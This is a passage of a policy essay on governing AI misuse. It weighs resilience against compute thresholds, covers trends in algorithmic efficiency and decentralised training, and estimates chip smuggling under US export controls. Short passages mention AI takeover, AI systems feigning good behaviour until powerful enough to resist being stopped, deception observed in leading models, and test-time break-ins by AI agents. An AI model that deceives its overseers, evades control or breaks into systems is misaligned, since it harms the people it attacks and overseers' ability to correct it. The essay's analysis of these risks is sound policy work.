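Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees that "any single point of control will be circumvented", but it recommends several layers of control, which could include compute thresholds and limits on access to finished models. The prospect of circumvention is a good reason not to rely on chip controls alone, but a weaker reason to do without them, since controls that will eventually fail may still be worth having until then.

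Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can do much within the model to prevent misuse. Suppose a criminal wants to trick a company's employees into revealing their passwords. The criminal asks one model to summarize public profiles and another to write a persuasive email. Both requests are ordinary, and the harmful plan exists only in the program that combines the results. A developer that monitors whole accounts, as OpenAI does, sees more than a single request but cannot see work done elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely mainly on defences where the attack arrives, with email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff who know what to look for.

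They call this approach resilience and divide its measures into four groups. One group protects society in general, for example by supporting a free press. Another builds the capacity to respond, for example by hiring technical experts into government or requiring developers to be transparent. A third includes early-warning systems, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They describe all of these as "no regret" policies, which would help whatever happens to AI.

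That label is slightly too strong. An early-warning system that turns out to be unneeded has some regret, as the term is used in planning under deep uncertainty, because the money could have gone elsewhere. But the regret is likely to be small. Hospitals face hackers and epidemics anyway, so most of the spending would be useful even if AI never added to either threat.

The last group of measures is much less robust than the rest because it relies on AI progress being gradual. It includes encouraging competition through open-weight releases and making AI widely available to defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but they still cautiously recommend them and ask policymakers to be ready to change course. Although a government can change its funding or competition policy, it cannot recall weights that people have already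 downloaded.

### Large model, small model or none

The best argument for resilience is that it can work even if no one knows how an attacker got help. For example, companies that make DNA to order for laboratories can screen an order by comparing the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. The table compares this screening with two other controls, for an attacker who needs to place such an order.

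| Source of the attacker's help | Limit on large training runs | Filter on the developer's servers | Screening of DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model run by its developer | Helps if it stopped the model from being trained | Helps | Helps |
| Small open-weight model | Does not help | Does not help | Helps |
| Books, colleagues or the attacker's own training | Does not help | Does not help | Helps |

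Screening can miss orders, so the comparison also depends on how well each control works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that screening stops 60 per cent of attackers whatever tools they use, while a limit on training stops 90 per cent of those who need a large model and nobody else. If all attackers need a large model, the limit stops 90 per cent of them and is the better control. If only half do, it stops 45 per cent of all attackers, while screening still stops 60 per cent. The limit stops more attackers than screening only if over two-thirds of them need a large model, and nobody knows whether that many do.

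Screening DNA orders works only if the attacker has to buy from a company that screens, and it does nothing about a cyberattack. A government that relies on screening does not have to predict which model an attacker will use, but it does have to guess the kind of attack. Compute controls can cover many kinds of harm, but only from large models. Protective masks and systems that detect outbreaks depend less on guessing the attack correctly, since they help against a wide range of diseases, including natural ones.

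Repairing software works in a similar way. Once a company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the update, nobody can use that flaw against them, with or without AI. In a later essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it fail. Anyone could download these tools for free, but they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

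This history is encouraging, though the transition to networked computers was not painless. Kapoor and Narayanan recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. They expect trouble again at schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which often lack the staff to defend themselves. Even after a flaw is found and fixed, attackers can use it against a hospital that takes a year to install the update.

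### Using the delay

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts much of this criticism but finds a use for limited restrictions. She was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. Toner shares their worry about terrorists but thinks they have misunderstood what such measures can achieve.

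Toner's argument depends on two opposing trends: training the best model becomes more expensive every year, while matching any given level of ability becomes cheaper. A government can therefore monitor the most advanced models by concentrating on a few enormous data centres. To stop novices from making a weapon, however, it has to control a fixed level of ability, and Toner says it often takes only a couple of years for a task that once needed a world-class cluster to run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip.

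She asks readers to imagine that bomb-makers needed less uranium each year. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI misuse would become more intrusive in the same way, and less effective.

Toner's "adaptation buffer" is the time between when people can clearly foresee that AI will soon have an ability and when that ability is widely available. During that time, a government could help power companies strengthen their networks, develop vaccines that work against many viruses, or stockpile protective equipment. She stresses that she isn't an expert in these fields and offers the examples only as a sketch.

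Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at predicting new abilities. If power companies need three years to replace their most vulnerable systems, and an ability becomes widespread two years after the first model has it, the work must start at least a year before that model exists. Toner's strategy therefore still requires a forecast, but only of one ability a few years ahead, and testers may be able to provide that.

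The delay may also be shorter than Toner hoped. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2026 that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the frontier. Their figure is not directly comparable with hers, because they counted models accessed through a developer's servers as well as open-weight ones, while she meant software that runs on a laptop. Still, a few months is not long enough to rebuild a power company's computer systems. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that the defences are urgent, but someone else could conclude from the same figures that governments should try harder to extend the delay.

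Toner still sees other uses for chip controls. She thinks export controls could limit how many organisations can build frontier clusters, and that functions in a chip's firmware might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement. On the other side of the debate, Lennart Heim, a lead author of the main paper on compute governance, co-wrote *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). That paper argues that controlling which systems people develop becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. It recommends adaptation as a complement to such control.

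### AI as ordinary computing

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes a more sweeping objection in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024). He denies that AI is a distinct thing that anybody could govern. He argues that what people call AI consists of software, the computing devices it runs on, the networks it exchanges data over and the digital records it learns from. Progress in AI has come from improvements in all four, so there is no clear line between governing AI and governing computing.

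Mueller therefore argues that anyone who seriously wanted to govern AI would have to control chip production, the internet, cloud companies, data and software. No state has authority over all of these, and trying to acquire it would threaten free expression and competition. *It's Just Distributed Computing* supports the argument with three short case studies of machine learning on the internet, which raised the same public concerns years before chatbots did.

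Mueller's argument is persuasive against a general programme to make AI safe, and against any plan to control small models, which run on the same machines as other software. It is less persuasive about large training runs. Sastry and colleagues estimated that data-centre AI chips were less than 1 per cent of the advanced chips made in 2022. A government can inspect a building that holds 20,000 of these chips without regulating the rest of the internet. Mueller would be right about large training runs too if dangerous AI no longer needed such buildings.

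### Slow laws and foreign developers

Institutions have to act in time. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) describe how the EU's AI Act nearly failed to cover general-purpose models, the technology it is now best known for regulating. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had categories for particular uses of AI but none for these models. Negotiators could add rules for them only because the Act was still being negotiated when the models became popular. Reuel and Undheim think that if the models had arrived after the law was passed, it might have been largely useless against them.

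They recommend binding minimum standards that regulators revise often. They also write, mistakenly, that the Act has no provision for changing its compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan address the problem of speed differently, by choosing a trigger that will need changing less often. Companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and a legislator with no technical training can follow a company's spending.

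Slow government may hinder resilience more than it hinders company regulation, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. A president can restrict a few AI companies by order, but preparing thousands of hospitals and water companies takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan think the American government is bad at this kind of work, and that its weakness makes emergency powers tempting. Their solution is better ordinary policymaking, but a strategy that depends on this improvement isn't robust in futures where government stays as it is.

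Foreign developers are a particular problem for rules on companies. Koonin (2026), a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, considers it broadly possible to regulate the use of AI within a country. But he argues that AI development at the global frontier is fundamentally different from earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses, because compliance is hard to verify. A disclosure law in California can reach a company that does business there, but not a secret laboratory in another country. Resilience has a clear advantage here, because a well-defended power grid is harder to attack from anywhere and its owner can improve it without a treaty.

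Another weakness is the reliance on companies' own reports, since most disclosure duties depend on what the developer chooses to look for. ARI says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years. Auditors and protected whistleblowers make lying riskier, but they help less when a company truthfully reports finding nothing because its tests were weak. A broad duty to report any dangerous tendency can be written without forecasting the harm, but because it doesn't specify the harm, it gives an inspector little to check. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that even with good regulation, the public will have to rely on developers for much of its information for the foreseeable future.

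### Preparing for failure

Mengesha argues that the companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and give little guidance on what to do if prevention fails. Even a safeguard that works 99 per cent of the time will probably fail at least once in 100 independent situations. A cloud company, a developer and an electricity supplier might then be discussing their response for the first time in the middle of an emergency.

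Other fields have arranged such things beforehand. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. Nuclear agencies share a standard scale for classifying incidents, so they don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. In the United States, designated agencies bring together the companies in each critical sector. These arrangements took decades to develop, often after accidents, and Mengesha doubts that there will be as much time for AI.

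He proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a set of possible emergencies, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what they would do in each one and what would prompt them to act. The authority would compare the plans and might find, for example, that a hospital network expected its cloud company to isolate an infected system while the cloud company was waiting for instructions from the hospital. Participants might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised.

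The registry suits deep uncertainty quite well, because people who disagree about how likely an emergency is can still agree on who should call whom. But nobody has tried it for AI, and it can include only scenarios that somebody has thought of. Practising for a dozen imagined emergencies would probably help with an unforeseen one, though that is a hope based on other fields.

Mengesha also explains why companies are unlikely to create such a system on their own. A company that slows down or keeps staff on standby bears the cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Uncertainty makes this problem worse. In experiments based on climate change, groups could avoid a shared disaster by contributing enough money. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. This is a good argument for making some preparation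 compulsory and for expecting little from a voluntary accord.

### Harms that leave no time to adapt

Resilience means absorbing a shock, recovering and doing better next time, so it helps least against a harm that spreads within hours or leaves no survivors. Toner says she doesn't like the world's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. She also excludes AI takeover from her argument. People have often adapted to dangerous tools, but they have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

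Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a catastrophe caused by an AI system acting against its makers' wishes is a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements ruled out a collision. They also expect organisations to give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at lesser tasks, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for some quickly would not be put in charge of a factory.

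An AI system might pretend to behave well until it had enough power to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have seen some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem and think AI will also help people detect it. They would rely on the same outer defences that protect against human attackers.

The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 pose a problem for the argument from gradual adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on customers being cautious about trusting AI with important work, but the break-ins happened during tests, before any customer had decided whether to trust the agents. The damage was nowhere near catastrophic, however, and stronger defences at the targets would have helped, which supports the case for resilience.

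Despite his interest in failure, Mengesha still thinks prevention is the better investment against risks to human survival. For lesser harms, the balance between prevention and resilience depends heavily on how long dangerous abilities remain difficult to copy. If an ability needed a large data centre for ten years after it appeared, governments could build most of the defences Toner has in mind before it spread. If it needed one for only six months, they would have to rely on whatever they had already built.

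## Will dangerous AI keep needing large, traceable computing power?

How long a dangerous AI ability stays hard to copy depends largely on the computation needed to reproduce it. Researchers estimate that this amount falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. After three years at the lower rate, reproducing an ability that takes a huge data centre today would still take a sizeable one. At the higher rate, a single server could do it in about two days.

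### What a threshold is for

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that current compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Much of her evidence comes from small models that outperform large ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. She also found that a growing number of models with over 13 billion weights on a public leaderboard scored below the best smaller model. She attributes much of the small models' success to cleaner training text and better training methods.

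These comparisons are based on the number of weights, but a compute threshold is set in training operations. A model with 8 billion weights takes as much computation to train as one with 176 billion if its developer uses 22 times as much text. Some of the small models may therefore have taken more compute to train than their size suggests.

Hooker's point about prediction is harder to answer. Researchers have a poor record of predicting the scale at which an ability will appear, so nobody can say whether 10^25 FLOP is the right number. Neither the American nor the European rules included a justification for their thresholds. Larger models produce more toxic text and memorize more private data, but these problems already occur in models far below either threshold.

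Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, concede that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, which tends to bring more abilities and, in turn, more risk, but each link is loose. They defend thresholds only as a first filter for picking out models that officials should examine more closely. European law already treats websites this way. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess its risks, although the number of users doesn't prove harm.

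Compute suits this job because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a cloud company can check it without reading the developer's code. It also rises with the developer's budget. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, assuming a low rental price for chips. Capability tests are a better guide to danger, but testers can't run them until a model exists.

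They also match the burden to the quality of the evidence. A crude measure can justify a light duty, such as notifying the government or running tests, but a heavy restriction needs a measure closer to the actual risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute thresholds should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that registering a model has little downside, and that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

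This is a good defence of the EU's rule, which mostly triggers tests and reports. It does not defend a ban on training above a threshold, such as the regime Barnett assumes, because developers' permission to train then depends on the threshold alone. If the threshold catches too many harmless models, a rule that triggers checks wastes some officials' time, while a ban stops useful work. Under a ban, a developer who stays below the threshold also faces no second check.

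There are good reasons both to lower and to raise the computing threshold used to filter models. Lowering it could catch dangerous models that would otherwise fall below it as developers learn to do more with less computation. Raising it would exclude more of the ordinary models that will exceed the current threshold as computation gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26, and a study warning that a threshold low enough to catch small dangerous models would disrupt a lot of harmless academic and business work.

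Hooker proposes setting the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentile would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but a model with a dangerous ability would drop out of scope once enough others had overtaken it, even though the ability was just as dangerous. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that researchers disagree about thresholds. Some support well-designed ones, some would avoid them, and some accept them only alongside better measures of risk.

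### Threefold or sixtyfold

Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a developer gets from a given amount of computation. The best-known estimate of how fast it improves comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, falling by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Their 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a yearly factor between 1.8 and 6.3.

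Other methods give similar answers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets about 3.5 by comparing models of different sizes from two families. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets about 3 from the cost of running a model at a given level of performance, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the first two figures are about the cost of training a model and the last is about the cost of using one.

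*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reaches a very different result. Based on models from 2023 to 2025, it estimates that the compute needed to match an existing ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works.

The table applies these rates over three years to an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The last column assumes Sastry and colleagues' training speed for the H100. It only illustrates the scale, since nobody would train a large model on one server.

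| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after three years | Time on one server with eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 1,300 years |
| 3x | 4 × 10^24 | 49 years |
| 16x | 2 × 10^22 | 4 months |
| 60x | 5 × 10^20 | 2 days |

At the threefold rate, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would take nearly five months, and an inspector would have a reasonable chance of finding it. The computing power needed for the ability would fall below the EU's threshold after about two years at that rate, or after seven months at the sixtyfold rate.

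Hardware also gets cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. If the run costs $70 million today, in three years it would cost about $1.2 million at the lower rate of algorithmic progress and about $150 at the higher rate.

A price of $150 is hard to believe, and a rate measured over two or three years may well not last another three. But even one year at the sixtyfold rate would reduce the compute needed more than three years at the threefold rate would.

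### Why the estimates disagree

The two best-known estimates cover different years and different stages of development. Ho and colleagues studied pre-training, the main training run, up to 2023. MIRI's estimate includes post-training, the later work that turns a raw model into a capable assistant. Heim and Koessler cite research in which post-training improved models as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. If developers made a one-time tenfold gain this way over two years, that alone would raise a threefold yearly rate to about 9.5-fold, and the rate would fall back afterwards.

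They also hold different measures of ability fixed. Ho and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text, while recent models are usually judged by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. Developers can train their models to do well on benchmarks, and the questions sometimes end up in the training text. A small recent model may therefore match a large older one on a benchmark without matching it at anything else.

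The estimated rate also depends on which models are used. MIRI fits its line through the most efficient models of their time, which gives a faster rate than an average would. A regulator has reason to care about that line, because a compute threshold fails as soon as one efficient developer gets under it. But a few unusual models or wrong guesses about developers' compute use can change the line's slope a great deal. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried to observe progress directly by comparing models with similar compute budgets over time. Its estimates ran from 0.1 to 1.6 units of capability a year, with a median of about 0.4.

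*The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. It adds that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. It also suggests that better data, rather than better algorithms, may account for most of the gain.

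The threefold rate has the best support as a measure of how quickly pre-training improved up to 2023. A government worried about criminals reproducing a known ability should probably expect a faster rate, because criminals can also use every improvement made after pre-training. The evidence for a sixtyfold rate is thin, but a robust plan would still work at tenfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the rate may also rise if AI systems take over more of the research.

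### Ability added after the main training run

Developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it do more computation before each answer, as OpenAI did with o1-mini. This is called inference scaling. Training compute and inference compute can partly replace each other. According to research cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, using 10 to 100 times as much compute for training can reduce the compute needed for each answer to about a tenth.

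If the exchange works equally well in reverse, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 or more by using about ten times as much computation for each answer. A person who needs only a few answers would hardly notice the extra computation. A group that wanted thousands of AI agents to work for weeks would need ten times as many chips, and might then need a data centre large enough to attract attention. Barnett similarly argues that if it takes a great deal of inference to reach a dangerous level, only the owners of large, already monitored clusters may be able to do it. So inference scaling weakens thresholds on training more than it weakens monitoring of data centres, although it weakens both against an attacker who needs only one good plan.

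Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, takes little computation. Heim and Koessler found that it usually takes around 1 per cent of the computation used in the original training, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. They would exclude it from a model's training total, because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and often work at a different company from the one that trained it. The AI Act suggests including it. For most models the choice makes little difference to the total. But 1 per cent more computation can increase a model's ability by far more than 1 per cent, and no method of counting operations can measure that gain.

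Distillation, where one model learns from another's output, also weakens the link between ability and compute. Ansari cites research showing that a distilled model could be about as capable as its teacher and still fall below a regulatory threshold. But someone first has to train the teacher, which takes a lot of compute. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to match an existing model, but it does not by itself let a developer with few chips reach an ability that nobody has reached before.

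The benchmark scores behind the sixtyfold estimate reflect both progress that followers copied from the leaders and progress they made independently. If much of the progress was copied, a government that slowed the leading developers would slow the followers too, and compute controls would work better than the estimate implies. The controls would still do little about abilities that the leading models already have.

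### Training across many sites

Training a large model has usually required thousands of chips in one place, because the chips constantly exchange data. Researchers have been reducing how much data they need to exchange. Ansari reports that, according to Kryś and colleagues (2025), it may now be feasible to train models over ordinary internet connections, and that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want limits built into chips, cite research that cut the required bandwidth by a factor of about 100, so they question how long restrictions on networking would remain useful.

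These models are still small. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training a model with 10 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. Kryś and colleagues think it is unclear how far decentralised training can keep up with the largest runs. Decentralised training could improve every year and still fall further behind if the largest runs grow faster.

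Decentralised training does not reduce the number of chips needed. A run of 10^26 FLOP still takes almost 4 million H100-days, wherever the chips are, and somebody has to buy or rent them. But decentralised training does away with the single large building and its conspicuous grid connection, which satellites can find. Sales records and chip registers would still work, though they would have to cover much smaller owners.

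Barnett lists possible responses, including a 2026 proposal to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters. Governments could also lower the size at which a cluster needs monitoring, or ask internet companies to look for suspicious traffic. Each of these measures would affect more people who have nothing to do with dangerous AI. Ansari thinks the largest training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if the trend continues. Mueller's objection that AI is just distributed computing would then apply to those runs too.

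### Thousands of chips to train, a few to run

Barnett describes a gap between the 10,000 or 100,000 chips that train a leading model and the few that run it. This gap may matter more than any of these trends. If the ratio is 1,000 to 1 and efficiency triples each year, it would take more than six years for the number of chips needed to train a model to fall by that factor. When a developer publishes the weights, the number needed to obtain the same ability falls by the same factor in a day.

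Epoch AI put the gap between the best open-weight models and the frontier at about four months in 2026, in line with the "few months" that Kapoor and Narayanan gave for publicly available models. Better algorithms alone cannot explain so short a gap. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, it falls by only about 30 per cent in four months, and even at a sixtyfold yearly rate it falls by about three-quarters. Developers of the best open models presumably still use large amounts of compute, perhaps with some help from distillation.

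The short gap is therefore evidence that several well-equipped developers are close together and that some of them publish their models. It is not evidence that small groups can train leading models. A rule on large training runs could apply to such a developer before it released anything, provided its government took part. If the developer is in a country outside the agreement, people everywhere can still download the model it publishes.

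Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, find the same difference when they consider how a secure-chip system might fail. Breaking an agreement on developing AI would require control of many compromised chips, while breaking one on using or fine-tuning a model might require only a few. Physical control of hardware is therefore much better suited to preventing the development of a dangerous model than to containing one whose weights are available.

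### If the frontier keeps moving

But efficiency also helps the leading developers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model. A company with a thousand times its rival's budget also benefits from each improvement, so it will usually reach new abilities first.

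Leading AI companies have also been raising their compute budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold.

Large developers may gain more from each new method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 to the adoption of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes helped more as training runs grew. If that is typical, an average rate of progress overstates how much a group with a small cluster gains. However, part of this evidence is extrapolated, and it concerns the period before the one MIRI studied.

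Aarne and Petrie think an international system of chip controls could govern the most powerful models, which they expect to be the biggest source of risk to international security. They accept that criminals and others could probably still get small amounts of unregistered compute.

Suppose a leading company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP this year, and a small group can never afford more than 10^23. If efficiency improves threefold a year for everyone, the small group can match this year's leading model in a little over six years. If it improves sixtyfold a year, the group can do so in 20 months. The company may quadruple its compute every year and pull further ahead, but that does not change when the small group reaches this year's level.

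The reply is therefore right about the newest abilities but wrong about any fixed one. Governments that control large clusters can expect to keep control of whatever only the largest models can do. But if a model that can help someone build a biological weapon exists today, building larger models does nothing to keep that skill out of reach. So compute controls should work better against loss of control over the most capable systems, where the danger mostly grows with the leading models, than against terrorism, where a particular skill may already be dangerous enough.

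Some skills may never need a large training run. Pilz and colleagues note that the original AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP, less than AlphaFold 2 and a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. At the speed assumed in the table, one H100 could do that in four days. They also mention models that predict how viruses interact with their hosts as specialized tools that might help someone make a weapon without much computation.

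The leaders' advantage could still protect people indirectly if defenders get the best models first. Pilz and colleagues suggest using these models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They are more doubtful about biology, where even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to design. A lead also matters less for tasks where performance has a limit. Once a model can write a working attack on an unpatched hospital computer, a better model can't improve the attack much, so latecomers with the older model are at little disadvantage.

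Pilz and colleagues accept most of these limits. They conclude that overseeing the companies with the most compute helps with the worst risks "at least for a time", and they want governments to use that time to prepare for the spread of the same abilities. This period closely resembles Toner's adaptation buffer. Based on the figures above, it could last six years or 20 months, or about four months if somebody publishes a comparable model.

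### Measurements that would settle it

Much of this dispute is about quantities that researchers could measure better. General benchmarks are a poor measure of the abilities that worry governments, because a model may improve faster at school mathematics than at planning a cyberattack. Researchers would learn more by choosing a few dangerous skills, keeping the test questions secret, and recording each year the least training compute used by any model that passed. These records could also guide the threshold adjustments that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose.

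| Measurement | Favours compute controls if | Counts against them if |
|---|---|---|
| Least training compute for a fixed dangerous skill | It falls about threefold a year or more slowly | It falls tenfold a year or more |
| The same, for developers with no access to a stronger model's output | It falls much more slowly | It falls about as fast |
| Inference needed for a smaller model to match a larger one at that skill | The task takes a large cluster | The task takes one server |
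| Largest decentralised run, as a share of the largest run anywhere | The share stays small | The share rises steadily |
| Time until an open-weight model has the skill | It is long enough to build defences | It is a few months |

The first two measurements would explain much of the gap between threefold and sixtyfold. The second would be the hardest to make, because text written by AI models is now all over the internet and developers may not know how much of it is in their training data. It could help to train small models with and without such text and compare how much computation each needs to reach the same skill level.

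Even good results would be weak evidence about dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

Researchers would also need to know how much compute each developer used. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023, so outsiders often have to estimate compute. The reporting rules that Heim and Koessler defend give governments better figures for models above a threshold. But settling this dispute would require data on models below the threshold, so a regulator would also have to ask for the training records of any small model that did unexpectedly well on a dangerous-skill test.

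## Have controls on chips held in practice?

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. This is the largest and longest-running attempt to govern AI through hardware, so it is the best available test of whether control at a choke point works. Large numbers of chips have reached China anyway. Whether the controls have failed depends on what they were meant to achieve, and American policy has been inconsistent about that.

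### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first broad rule on 7 October 2022. It restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, equipment for making them and computers containing them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rule a year later. Later changes both tightened and loosened the controls, as shown in the table, which draws partly on the history in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

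| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the limits and widens their scope |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which revises the chip controls and adds one on model weights |
| April 2025 | The Commerce Department requires a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier limits |
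| May 2025 | The department announces that it will withdraw the diffusion rule |
| July 2025 | The United States lifts the H20 restriction, and China later restricts imports of the chip itself |
| Late 2025 | The Trump administration allows sales of the more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | BIS limits shipments to five more countries and Chinese companies' use of chips abroad |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have controlled the weights of some advanced closed models as well as chips. The government never enforced it.

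The H200 decision replaced a ban on sales to China with a cap. Excélsior's *Nvidia vigilará sus chips en el extranjero para evitar contrabando hacia China* notes that the H200 is less advanced than Nvidia's newest chips, which remain restricted. Licence conditions in the Federal Register (2026) limited a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it shipped to customers in the United States. Few Chinese buyers seem to have bought any H200s. Nvidia said in August 2026 that its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was close to zero, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

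A ban is meant to deny China a type of chip, so a smuggled chip defeats its purpose. Smuggling does less harm to a ration, which lets China have some chips and aims only to keep American buyers ahead. The changes in the rules also make the record harder to interpret, because smugglers had more to gain when the rules were tighter.

### How many chips got through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers estimate the number from court documents and press reports. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers simulated two broad smuggling routes many times, each time using different guesses for uncertain quantities such as order size.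 At the median, smuggled chips provided a tenth of the training compute that China acquired that year, but the share could have been anywhere from 1 to 40 per cent.

As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI later estimated how many chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. It counted in H100-equivalents, so a newer and faster chip counts as more than one. Smuggled chips leave the legal supply chain and are then sold in China, so Epoch estimated the total separately from evidence at each stage. Evidence of chips leaving the supply chain gave a median of about 530,000, and evidence from the Chinese resale market gave about 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90 per cent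 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of the uncertainty is about undetected smuggling. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming all of those chips reached China, the true total would be about 375,000 if investigators had found 80 per cent of it, or 1.2 million if they had found a quarter. Epoch AI's median guess is that they found a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but its estimate also allows for false allegations and chips that never arrived.

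| Evidence | Amount | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One plea deal | 1,776 chips | Covers a single case |
| All public allegations, 2024–2025 | Nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents | Prosecutors have not proved most of them in court |
| CNAS's model, 2024 only | About 140,000 chips | Extrapolates from known cases |
| Epoch AI's model, to the end of 2025 | About 660,000 H100-equivalents | Depends on a guess about undetected smuggling |

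The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same two years, well within Epoch AI's range. The agreement offers only limited reassurance, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS. A mistake by CNAS could therefore affect all three estimates.

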